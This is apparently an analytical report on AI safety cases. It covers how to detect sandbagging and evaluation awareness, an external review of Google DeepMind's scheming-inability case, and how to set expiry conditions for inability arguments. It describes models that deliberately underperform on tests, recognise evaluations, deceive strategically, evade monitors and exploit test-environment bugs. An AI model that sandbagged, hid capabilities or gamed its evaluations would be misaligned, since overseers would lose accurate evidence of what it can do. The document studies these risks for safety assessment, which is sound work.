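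Evaluators can also look for sandbagging without removing it, but no method is reliable yet. *Noise Injection* adds random noise to a model's weights, which usually makes a model worse but can improve a sandbagging model by disrupting whatever suppresses the capability. The paper calls this effect a reliable signal, but Taylor and colleagues found it much weaker in Cedar and Oak. On tasks where these models sandbagged, their best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where they performed well. Models that had only been instructed to sandbag typically doubled their scores.

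Another check, from forensic psychology, looks for scores below chance. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A person who gets only 10 right almost certainly knew many of the answers and avoided them, since luck produces a score that low less than once in 1,000 tests. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. The check also wouldn't work for M's intrusion, where a model that lacks the skill already scores zero.

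The most recent approach is to examine the model's internals. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text. They gave four open models the same 400 questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. Heads that normally worked together became less closely connected when the models sandbagged. This held for all four models and all four methods of grouping the heads. Switching off the heads that had changed most recovered some of the suppressed performance, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models answered honestly.

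The result is encouraging, but the method finds those heads by comparing an honest run with a sandbagging run. If a model sandbagged for reasons of its own, evaluators would not know which of its runs were honest. Every experiment described here has a version of this problem, because the researchers induced the sandbagging themselves. Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag to serve their own goals. Both of their sandbagging models also came from the same base model.

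### Models that recognise a test

A model that sandbags only in tests has to recognise them. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and frontier models have a good deal of it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked them which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

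The scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's models, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current ones may well score higher.

Weak elicitation affects these measurements too. An earlier study had used the same five questions for every model, and Li and colleagues found that this could lower a model's score by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen to suit it. The source of the real conversations also affected the results. All the models, whichever company made them, rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

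Counting how often models mention being in a test gives a lower figure. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and models that don't reason in text before answering mention it less than 1% of the time.

Recognition could badly damage the evidence about M. Suppose M recognises a trial intrusion with probability q, always fails on purpose when it does, and otherwise succeeds with probability p. The chance of 60 failures in a row is then

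(1 − p(1 − q))^60

Setting this to 5% as before gives p ≈ 4.9% / (1 − q). If M recognises half of its tests (q = 0.5), the upper bound on p doubles to nearly 10%. In *EvalDetectBench*, three leading models assigned an average probability above 0.83 that test records from a group of common benchmarks were tests. With q = 0.83, the 60 failures rule out only success rates above 29%, and with q = 0.95, only those above 97%.

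This is a worst case, because a model may recognise a test and still do its best. The evidence that models act on this recognition is mixed, and it is weaker for capability tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research showing that models react less to capability tests than to safety tests. It also cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed their rate of complying with requests by more than 1%, and another in which saying that a situation was a test had little effect on behaviour. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour.

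It seems unlikely, then, that a small model such as M failed 60 intrusions on purpose. But M's developer can't base an inability argument on this, because "M recognises tests and tries its best anyway" is a claim about M's dispositions. An argument that depends on that claim is partly a trustworthiness argument.

### The circularity objection

The problem is worst when the missing capability is strategic awareness, meaning the ability to understand one's own situation and act on it to reach a goal. Google DeepMind's scheming case relies on tests for something close to this, and its external reviewers raised sandbagging as a complaint. Such tests are least reliable for the models they are meant to catch, because a model with plenty of strategic awareness may recognise the test, see a reason to look harmless, and fail on purpose. Its result would then look like that of a model that lacks the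 capability.

Suppose reviewers put the probability that a model has strategic awareness at 10%, and think that half of such models would hide it. Suppose also that the test catches every model that doesn't hide. If the model fails, the probability that it has the awareness falls to

0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 5.3%

More failed tests of the same kind won't lower the probability that the model has the ability, because the only capable models not yet ruled out are those that hide it, and they would fail the next test too. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument for alignment tests. If a model bases its behaviour on signs that it is being evaluated, no finite set of evaluations can identify how it behaves elsewhere.

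The same objection applies to direct measurements of evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say neither their work nor earlier work has tested.

One way to detect sandbagging is to test a series of earlier and smaller models that are too weak to sandbag, predict the next model's score, and investigate if it falls short. This works reasonably well when each model is only a little stronger than the last, but a lower score than predicted is a noisy signal. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, and nobody has suggested that sandbagging explains this. The trend also depends on how evaluators run the tests. For models released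 over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. And if a model gains strategic awareness in a sudden jump, evaluators can't predict it from earlier models.

Tests of precursor abilities are more useful for a weak model. To sandbag strategically, a model has to recognise the test, see why failing would help it, work out how to fail, and keep this up over many tasks. Evaluators can test these abilities separately. A model that is only beginning to acquire them can't yet hide them well, so regular testing should catch them early. *Below-Chance Blindness* offers some support because its small models were clumsy at underperforming even when told to. However, Taylor and colleagues say that frontier models already have many of the prerequisites for sandbagging. This reply could therefore work for M, but it largely no longer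 works for the strongest models. It also doesn't cover a model trained to sandbag, which needs no strategy of its own.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the only reply that does not depend on the model's answers. In the auditing game, a simple detector trained to recognise dishonesty gave raised readings on Cedar across many tasks when the transcripts looked innocent. But it also reacted to double negatives from honest models, and the blue team did not trust it enough to act on its readings. Researchers can calibrate such detectors only on models they have told or trained to deceive, and nobody knows whether a model that sandbagged for its own reasons would look the same inside. For now, researchers have good reason to investigate a raised reading, but a normal one adds only a little to the case for inability.

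The developer can also set conservative thresholds and give up the inability argument well before test results reach the dangerous level. This works well against weak elicitation because researchers have measured how much it tends to understate a model's ability. The sevenfold gain that AISI found from extra computation would raise a time horizon of 30 minutes to three and a half hours, still far below M's 40 hours. A margin helps much less against sandbagging, since a model that fails on purpose can score low enough to stay under even a conservative threshold.

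For sandbagging, the threshold has to be based on the ability to sandbag, measured by whether a model can lower its score to match a weaker model's when instructed. The ability to recognise tests would be too strict a criterion, since even the weakest of the 12 models in *EvalDetectBench* recognised them at a rate well above chance. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can already lower their scores in this way. The developer of such a model should fine-tune it on good demonstrations of the task and show that it still fails before counting a failed test as evidence of inability.

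## An external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing unintended goals. This inability argument depends on tests for strategic awareness. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported a review of the argument by six outsiders. They found problems with the claim, the tests and the doubts left open. They also found that Google was working to build abilities that a model must lack for the argument to hold, a problem that better tests would not fix.

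### Two missing abilities

Google DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need stealth, the ability to get round oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, the ability to work out relevant facts about its own deployment and use them. The company then claims, from test results, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. If H is severe harm, S is stealth and A is awareness, the argument is:

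H ⇒ (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

This inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

The first premise rests mostly on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three routes to harm that the company had in mind: sabotaging code, research and people's decisions.

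The second premise rests on five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. In one awareness test, a setting limits the model to answers too short for its task, and the model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the setting.

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though for some this was their first safety case. They used Assurance 2.0. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so the group would not settle on one view too early. They then divided up the work of checking the logic, weighing the evidence and looking for counter-examples, aiming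 to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. Some documents the reviewers call missing, such as a full hazard analysis, may therefore exist inside the company.

### A claim wider than its evidence

The top claim is that model X, used in deployment Y, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It doesn't mention scheming, so read literally it also covers a misaligned model that causes a disaster openly or by mistake. "X" and "Y" are placeholders, although the evidence concerns particular models. The paper's abstract is more cautious than its diagram, calling the model "almost certainly incapable".

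"Deployment Y" is an internal deployment, but Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it covers only its own staff or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A reviewer can't judge the oversight without knowing who it covers.

The reviewers understood that the company chose the broad wording on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This wording makes the claim much harder to support, because none of the sixteen tests is designed to measure how often the model makes harmful mistakes. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the claim to scheming in a stated setting or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm. Narrowing it is the better choice, since tests of stealth and awareness could at least provide evidence about that claim.

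The reviewers also object to basing the conclusion on the model lacking only one of the two abilities. They argue that a model with stealth but no awareness could still cause severe harm if someone put the relevant information in its prompt, so they want the developer to show that the model lacks both.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that the model has the stealth and an independent 10% chance that it has the awareness. If harm requires both, the chance that the model has what it needs is 0.5%. If either is enough, the chance is 14.5%, or 29 times as high. The objection is therefore serious, but only if the first premise is wrong. If severe harm does require both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. Even then, 0.5% would be too optimistic, because the evidence for both abilities comes from similar tests, and a model that failed on purpose could mislead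 the evaluators about both.

### What the tests supported

To weigh the evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. In symbols, for a claim C and evidence E:

odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

If the odds start even, results that are ten times as likely under the claim raise its probability to 91%. Results that are only 1.5 times as likely raise it to 60%. These figures are illustrations, because the reviewers declined to publish numbers. They thought the estimates would be too subjective and the pieces of evidence too entangled, so they used words:

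| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good stand-in for the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The safety case needs the claims in the bottom row. The reviewers had several reasons for rating them so low.

The eleven awareness tests amount to about three distinct tests. Nine check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model could fail all nine configuration tests for one reason, such as giving up too early, and still know a good deal about its situation.

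Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim much support. In one, the model has to cover up what it has done, and in the other it has to get prohibited content past a monitor. The customer-support test is less informative because a model could fail it through poor planning. The remaining two counted slightly against the claim. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time, though the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth. Google DeepMind itself warned that its human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt".

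The reviewers' other complaint is that the company tested only the language model, which is one of eleven components in the reviewers' own description of a deployed system. The others include the prompts, memory, tools, monitors and the people who assign and check the work, and they can supply part of an ability that the model lacks. A prompt may contain information about where the model is running, and stored notes may let it build up knowledge over many sessions, which a single-session test would miss.

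"Only one" is slightly unfair, because the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer, and Google repeated them on Gemini 3 Pro with scaffolding that made the model reason and reflect. But the criticism is correct about memory and context, which matter most for awareness. A developer that wants to claim its deployed agent lacks awareness should test the agent with the notes and documents its staff would give it.

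### Can an accident refute a claim about scheming?

One premise of the case is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labels the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph that makes the comparison with employees. They offer two main counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone made a change through a privileged route and the ordinary checks failed to stop it, so the disaster required no skilled concealment.

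Google DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so it falls short of the reviewers' own threshold. CrowdStrike probably meets it, since the reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. However, the article they cite is headlined "up to £2.3bn", which is an upper estimate.

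The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as Google DeepMind worded it, because the premise doesn't require the harm to be intentional. The outage also counts against the broad top claim, which Google DeepMind meant to hold whether or not the model was scheming.

The accident makes the narrower claim, that a scheming model would need top human-level stealth, less plausible but doesn't disprove it. If ordinary checks let a disastrous change through because it looked routine, a saboteur might only have to make a change look routine. But people who make an honest mistake have nothing to hide, so their mistake can't show how much hiding a saboteur would have to do. Companies also release vast numbers of updates, and very few do anything like this much damage. A saboteur would have to find such a damaging change deliberately, which takes engineering skill but perhaps not exceptional stealth.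 The reviewers are suitably careful, saying only that the examples put pressure on the premise and weaken the inference.

A better counter-example would be someone of ordinary skill who deliberately hid what they were doing. The reviewers mention such a case in passing, at the French bank Société Générale, and should have made more of it. In 2008 the bank lost €4.9 billion closing positions that a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had concealed. Kerviel acted covertly and deliberately, and the loss was well over $1 billion. Google DeepMind could reply that his stealth was exceptional, but it would first have to define "top human-level".

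### Doubts left open

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, and Google DeepMind had already named half of them. The company acknowledged, for example, that an AI may act faster than people can respond, that it may get weaker oversight than an employee because oversight costs money, that the tests may be too specific, and that poor elicitation or sandbagging may have lowered the scores. It called the defeaters it named important but said the case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk from any of them or explain why that risk was acceptable.

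In Assurance 2.0, doubts left in that state make the top claim unsupported. The case would have failed even if Google DeepMind had not published its doubts, because the reviewers found ten more on their own. The company had done the harder part by naming its doubts, but it still had to say how likely each problem was and how it would affect the conclusion.

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the conclusion does not follow from what the company has shown.

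The counter-case on testing combines sandbagging, the narrow test suites and a more general objection to relying on behaviour. Systems that can cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and the reviewers say nobody can show that by testing a system from the outside. The arithmetic supports this, since showing it at 95% confidence would take about three billion independent runs without a failure. But no frontier developer could meet this standard with any kind of argument now available, so the objection is more a reason not to rest any high-stakes deployment on tests alone than a fault in Google DeepMind's case.

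In the counter-case on oversight, the reviewers point out that "default oversight" has no content until the company says who checks the model's work, how quickly they can respond and who can shut it down. They also doubt the comparison with employees, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake and together produce more work than people can read.

The last counter-case concerns the company rather than the model. Good test results for one version are of little use if nobody controls later changes, protects the testing software or has the authority to stop a release. CrowdStrike is a much better example here than it was against the claim about stealth, because a bad update caused the damage even though the company had validated the product.

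### How long the case was supposed to last

Google DeepMind said its conclusion covered "immediate successors" to the model within four months. The reviewers call this boundary informal because the company did not define it by anything measurable. If a successor arrived in the third month with much better situational awareness, readers could not tell from the case whether the conclusion still applied.

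Such a successor was a real possibility because the missing abilities are commercially useful. An agent that understands its situation needs less supervision to finish a job. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception draws on an understanding of what other people believe, which also makes a chatbot better. The reviewers' "fundamental concern" is that the developer would be working throughout the period of validity to introduce the capabilities that could defeat its argument.

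The reviewers therefore asked for a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They also recommended specifying what would trigger a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in measured capability or a wider deployment. They didn't propose a particular observation for this case. An attempt would have been useful, because it is difficult to choose one when the tests themselves are in doubt.

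In November 2025, six months after the case appeared, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Overall, it performed about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models, better on some challenges and worse on others. This is only modest evidence that the forecast was right, because Google reused tests that a stealthy model could fail on purpose.

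According to the same report, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Once a model gains either ability, that argument expires, but the propensity for deception may remain. Readers outside Google can't easily tell how close this is. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains for the next model on machine-learning research and misalignment without giving the details.

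Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, moves towards what the reviewers wanted. It makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level", which a model reaches when Google can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google then has to assess the remaining risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. This names the ability and attaches a consequence to it, which the 2025 case did not. But the framework gives no test score or observation that would show a model had reached the level, so the decision still depends on Google's judgement.

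### A deployment decision or a research paper?

The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, but they admit they couldn't tell whether Google had used it for one. If it was a research paper, some of their complaints don't apply, since a paper that proposes a method isn't expected to include, for example, a hazard log.

Some evidence supports the research reading. Google describes its work on misalignment as exploratory and does not connect these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk. The dates also fit, since Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in late March 2025 without a published safety report (Fortune, 2025) and the scheming case did not appear until May. However, staff may have had the results earlier, the case is about internal use rather than the public launch, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case.

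The case most likely began as research and later became part of how Google judges its models. The reply about deception in Gemini 3 Pro is an example of the later use. It is therefore fair to apply deployment standards to the argument as Google now uses it, even if they are strict for the original paper.

The paper also deserves credit for being explicit enough to criticize, which makes it more useful than a vaguer document would have been. The reviewers praise its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and call it unusually explicit about its argument and some of its defeaters compared with most public safety justifications. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also credits the work for its detail and for releasing the tests openly. It notes that the tests cover capabilities and not propensities, but an inability argument needs only the capabilities.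 The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular.

### Reuse for a robot company's coding agent

In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues tried to use the case for a practical decision. Stephen Barrett had led the earlier review, so this was a follow-up by some of the same people rather than an independent check. They imagined a robotics company, RobotCorp, that makes machines that work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's coding agent would be based on Gemini 2.5, and the company hopes to use Google DeepMind's case as a ready-made component of its own safety case.

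Google DeepMind's scheming case doesn't fit as a component of a customer's safety case, because it assumed oversight inside Google and a customer buys the model without that oversight. RobotCorp also counts a loss above $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty as unacceptable, so its financial limit is a hundredth of the $1 billion that the reviewers had assumed. The scheming case also still had open defeaters. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the supposed inability case "was in fact a control case" because of its assumptions about oversight.

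RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The company allocates a quarter of that risk, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. For harm through product code, it relies on the inherited argument that the agent can't scheme, physical limits on the robots that apply regardless of the code, and checks that catch harmful code before it enters the product. The draft allocates the whole 1 in 40,000 to product code, which leaves nothing for scheming that causes harm in other ways. Barrett and colleagues say the allocations are unfinished.

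They list 18 defeaters, of which 11 concern inability. Many, they say, would be fatal to an inability argument alone, but they don't mark which. Their severity ratings give the best indication. They rate three of the 11 as high and call a fourth "structural":

- A model with situational awareness could recognise the tests and change its behaviour.
- The evidence that both abilities are missing comes from the same method of testing.
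- Scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might give the agent stealth that the tested model lacked.
- An AI might use strategies that no human would, in which case "top human-level" is the wrong measure, and nobody has a better one.

Any of these would leave the inability conclusion unsupported. They would weaken RobotCorp's overall case less, because the robots' physical limits and the code checks don't depend on the agent being unable to scheme.

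Barrett and colleagues advise removing the inability branch from the next version. Its defeaters remain open, its evidence gave only weak support for the claims that matter, and it is incoherent to rely on an argument that they elsewhere describe as flawed. Even if the other two arguments are strong, a weak third one can do harm once someone puts numbers on it. Suppose that the agent is certain to attempt sabotage, and that the code checks and the physical limits each fail independently once in 200 attempts. Both then fail together once in 40,000 attempts (200 × 200), which meets the target. If the company also assumes, without adequate support, a 50% chance that the agent can't scheme, it could weaken both protections until each fails once in about 141 attempts and still calculate the same overall risk.

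Removing the inability branch should move the doubt about hidden capability to the control argument. Barrett and colleagues deliberately leave sandbagging out of their treatment of code oversight because, they argue, it belongs with inability and the checks examine the code itself, not the evaluation results. But RobotCorp has to measure how well those checks work by planting harmful changes and counting how many the checks catch. If the agent can hide faults better than the people who planted the test faults, the measured rate will overstate how often the checks catch the agent's.

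They are more thorough about capability growth. They record as a defeater that showing the checks are adequate on the first day does not show they are adequate for a version of the agent that arrives a month later. They therefore tie the claim to a stated model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, RobotCorp must repeat the evaluation, and until the agent passes, it may propose code but not merge it into the product. The company thus keeps the claim up to date during the three months instead of assuming that nothing will change.

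This is a clear improvement on "immediate successors", because an engineer can check whether the model version has changed and knows what to do if it has. But the rule covers only configuration changes. RobotCorp's programmers might learn to get much more out of the same agent, or the agent might accumulate months of notes about the codebase, without anyone changing the model, scaffold or permissions.

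## Stating when the argument expires

An expiry condition needs an observable, a threshold, a named person who measures it, and a consequence that takes effect without further debate. Unlike RobotCorp's rule, a promise to "revisit the safety case if capabilities increase significantly" gives an engineer nothing to check, because it doesn't define how much is significant. A company could also keep that promise by revisiting the case and changing nothing.

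The doubts about M that are false today but may become true don't have this form yet. "Someone uses better scaffolding" can't end the argument as it stands, because someone somewhere is always improving scaffolding. The developer has to ask what better scaffolding would do to M that could make the claim false. It would let M complete longer intrusions, and the developer can measure that. The condition might then read:

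> Every month, the head of evaluations tests version 1.0 with the best scaffolding available. If M completes a practice intrusion that would take a specialist 8 hours, even once in 20 attempts, nobody may rely on the inability argument. The developer disables M's command line and browser the same day and keeps them disabled until it has another argument that M is safe.

The threshold is 8 hours rather than the 40 in the claim because an attacker may elicit more capability from M than the developer does.

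The argument expires if the model gains any tool that wasn't on the tested list. The doubt about fine-tuning needs two expiry conditions, one for selling fine-tuning as a service and one for theft of the weights. Because a theft can go unnoticed, an unexplained copy or login should be enough to trigger the second condition, even without proof of theft.

A condition also has to cover the case where nobody takes the measurement. If the argument stays in force after a skipped test, a developer can prolong it by postponing tests. Treating a skipped test as a crossed threshold is safer.

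### Seven kinds of condition

A new version or fine-tune is easy to notice when the developer makes the change itself. This condition covers the developer's new training, but not capability gains that leave the weights unchanged, or fine-tuning by someone who steals the weights. It can also be too strict, since a developer that updates its model weekly would never have a valid argument. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, dealt with this problem in November 2025 when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR concluded that the model was an incremental step beyond GPT-5, with no risky changes to its architecture, access or training incentives, and so could build on its earlier findings. M's developer could likewise let a minor update inherit the argument once the updated model fails a short set of the same tests.

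The developer can also see new tools, access or users, at least when it introduces them itself. Extra users matter even if each has the same access as before. The claim about M allows for six specialist-months of effort, and millions of people given free accounts could together exceed that within days. This condition misses tools that customers connect without telling anyone, and slow changes such as the notes an agent builds up over months.

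A capability score can reveal an improvement from any source that affects the test, including one that nobody listed. But it can't reveal a capability that the model hides, and the test may stop working as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, meaning that the model scored too near the top for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release. An inability argument should therefore expire when its test saturates, unless the developer is already using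 a harder one.

Cheating can also make a score useless. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR estimated the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these robust. With a threshold of 40 hours, the argument would hold only if cheating counted as failure, so the developer has to choose the scoring rule before the test. For M, a run that reaches the customer records by an unplanned route should count as a success, because real intruders also use unplanned routes.

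A precursor ability can give an earlier warning. AISI describes precursors as "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities". For M, these might include moving from one machine to another inside a network, or keeping track of a plan over a full day's work. The developer can test for them while M is still far from completing a whole intrusion. In its criticism of the Opus 4.6 case, METR asked for more such leading indicators. A precursor gives no warning if the model can cause the harm without it, and even a necessary one may appear only shortly before the dangerous capability.

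A new elicitation method can be a trigger before anyone has applied it to M. If a published technique doubles the length of the tasks that similar models can complete, the developer should try it on M within days instead of waiting for the next monthly test. But attackers may keep their best techniques secret, and this condition doesn't cover those.

A change in the threat can defeat the argument even if M stays the same. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in widely used software that cuts the 40-hour intrusion to 10 hours. M then needs only a quarter of the ability it needed before. The developer can watch for such publications and for reports of thefts by comparable models, but precise thresholds for either are hard to set, and successful attackers may not reveal their methods.

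An expiry date is the crudest condition because it is unrelated to what M can do. M might become dangerous a week after release or remain harmless for years. But all the other conditions depend on somebody noticing a change, while a date ends the argument even if everyone misses it. A date also limits how long an unlisted change can go unexamined.

A safety case that sets an end date also needs to say what happens on that date. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, the 2024 proposal by Balesni and co-authors, claims that deployment poses no unacceptable risk "within its 1 year lifetime". A reader of *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, a post that summarises the proposal, asked whether this meant that the developer would withdraw or update the system after a year, or only that the year kept the assessment manageable. The year is an expiry condition if the developer has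 to withdraw the system when it ends. If the year only limits what the assessors consider, the system may still be running in month 13 without a safety argument that covers it.

### Calculating the time left

The developer can calculate a date instead of choosing a round number. Let m be the length of the longest intrusion that M completes in testing, measured in hours of a specialist's time. Suppose this length doubles every d months as the developer releases better models. After t months, the current model will complete intrusions of length

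m × 2^(t/d)

An attacker may get more out of the model than the developer did. The elicitation allowance, e, is the factor by which the attacker might lengthen the tasks. The family of models becomes dangerous when the attacker can reach the threshold θ:

e × m × 2^(t/d) = θ

Solving for t gives d × log2(θ / (e × m)). The developer can't wait that long, because it needs r months to retest the model and add safeguards. The time left before it has to start is therefore

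t = d × log2(θ / (e × m)) − r

For M's family, let m = 1 hour, e = 2.5, θ = 40 hours, d = 3 months and r = 4 months. The attacker can already manage 2.5 hours, one-sixteenth of the threshold. Closing that gap takes four doublings, or 12 months. Subtracting the 4 months for retesting and safeguards leaves 8 months.

If e is 5 instead of 2.5, the time left falls to 5 months, since doubling the allowance removes one doubling time. If d is 2 months instead of 3, the time left falls to 4 months. With both changes, it falls to 2 months. A developer could defend any of these four answers, so it should plan for the shortest unless it has good evidence for a longer one.

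The allowance depends on how much effort the developer put into testing M. AISI's sevenfold gain from a larger token budget would reduce t to 3.5 months if M's developer had tested only with the smaller budget. An allowance of 2.5 is reasonable only if the developer has already used a large budget and the best public scaffolding.

The 4 months for r might consist of a month's wait for the next scheduled test, two weeks of testing, and ten weeks to build and check safeguards. Two weeks is a modest allowance for testing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs.

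The value of m is easy to get wrong because evaluators usually report the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The claim about M fails after one success in 20 attempts, which is a much lower bar. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates and expects a model's 80% length to be about a quarter of its 50% length. A curve with both properties is

p = 1 / (1 + L/h)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length L, and h is the 50% length. If h is 1 hour, the chance of success on a 40-hour intrusion is 1/41, or 2.4%. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39%. Nobody should trust the curve that far from the data, but it shows that a 50% length of 1 hour would be no basis for claiming 8 months. For M, m has to be the longest intrusion that it completes at least once in 20 attempts.

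Measurement error in m can also shorten the time left. METR (2026) reports that, on its newer task set, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. If M's true length were 2.3 hours instead of 1, the time left would fall from 8 months to about 4.4.

### Which doubling time to use

METR's original data showed task lengths doubling about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, which would give M's family 24 months. The trend has since sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's fit as of October 2026 at a doubling about every 129 days (4.2 months) since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate M's family would have about 13 months, or between 10 and 17 across the interval.

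Progress may have been faster still in the past year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an assessment that METR carried out inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Dividing 4.2 months by 1.4 gives a doubling time of 3 months, and dividing it by 1.9 gives 2.2. These doubling times are rough because the index doesn't measure task length, and probably too short because the 129-day fit already includes some of the recent acceleration. Still, 3 months is a sensible central value for M's family, and 2 months is a reasonable cautious one.

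The doubling time could also shrink while the argument is in force. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI now accounts for most of the speedup in progress at Anthropic and that the effect could compound. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, four doublings that began at 3 months would take about 8.9 months (3 + 2.4 + 1.92 + 1.54) instead of 12, and M's family would have just under 5 months left instead of 8.

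There is also evidence that m may be too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from the benchmark were 33 times those in OpenAI's work and 41 times those in Google's. METR also finds that agents usually do better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. If m were too high by a factor of 33, M's family would gain another 15 months. The developer shouldn't claim those months without testing M on realistic networks, because an attacker can choose targets that suit the model, whereas an employee can't choose office work that way.

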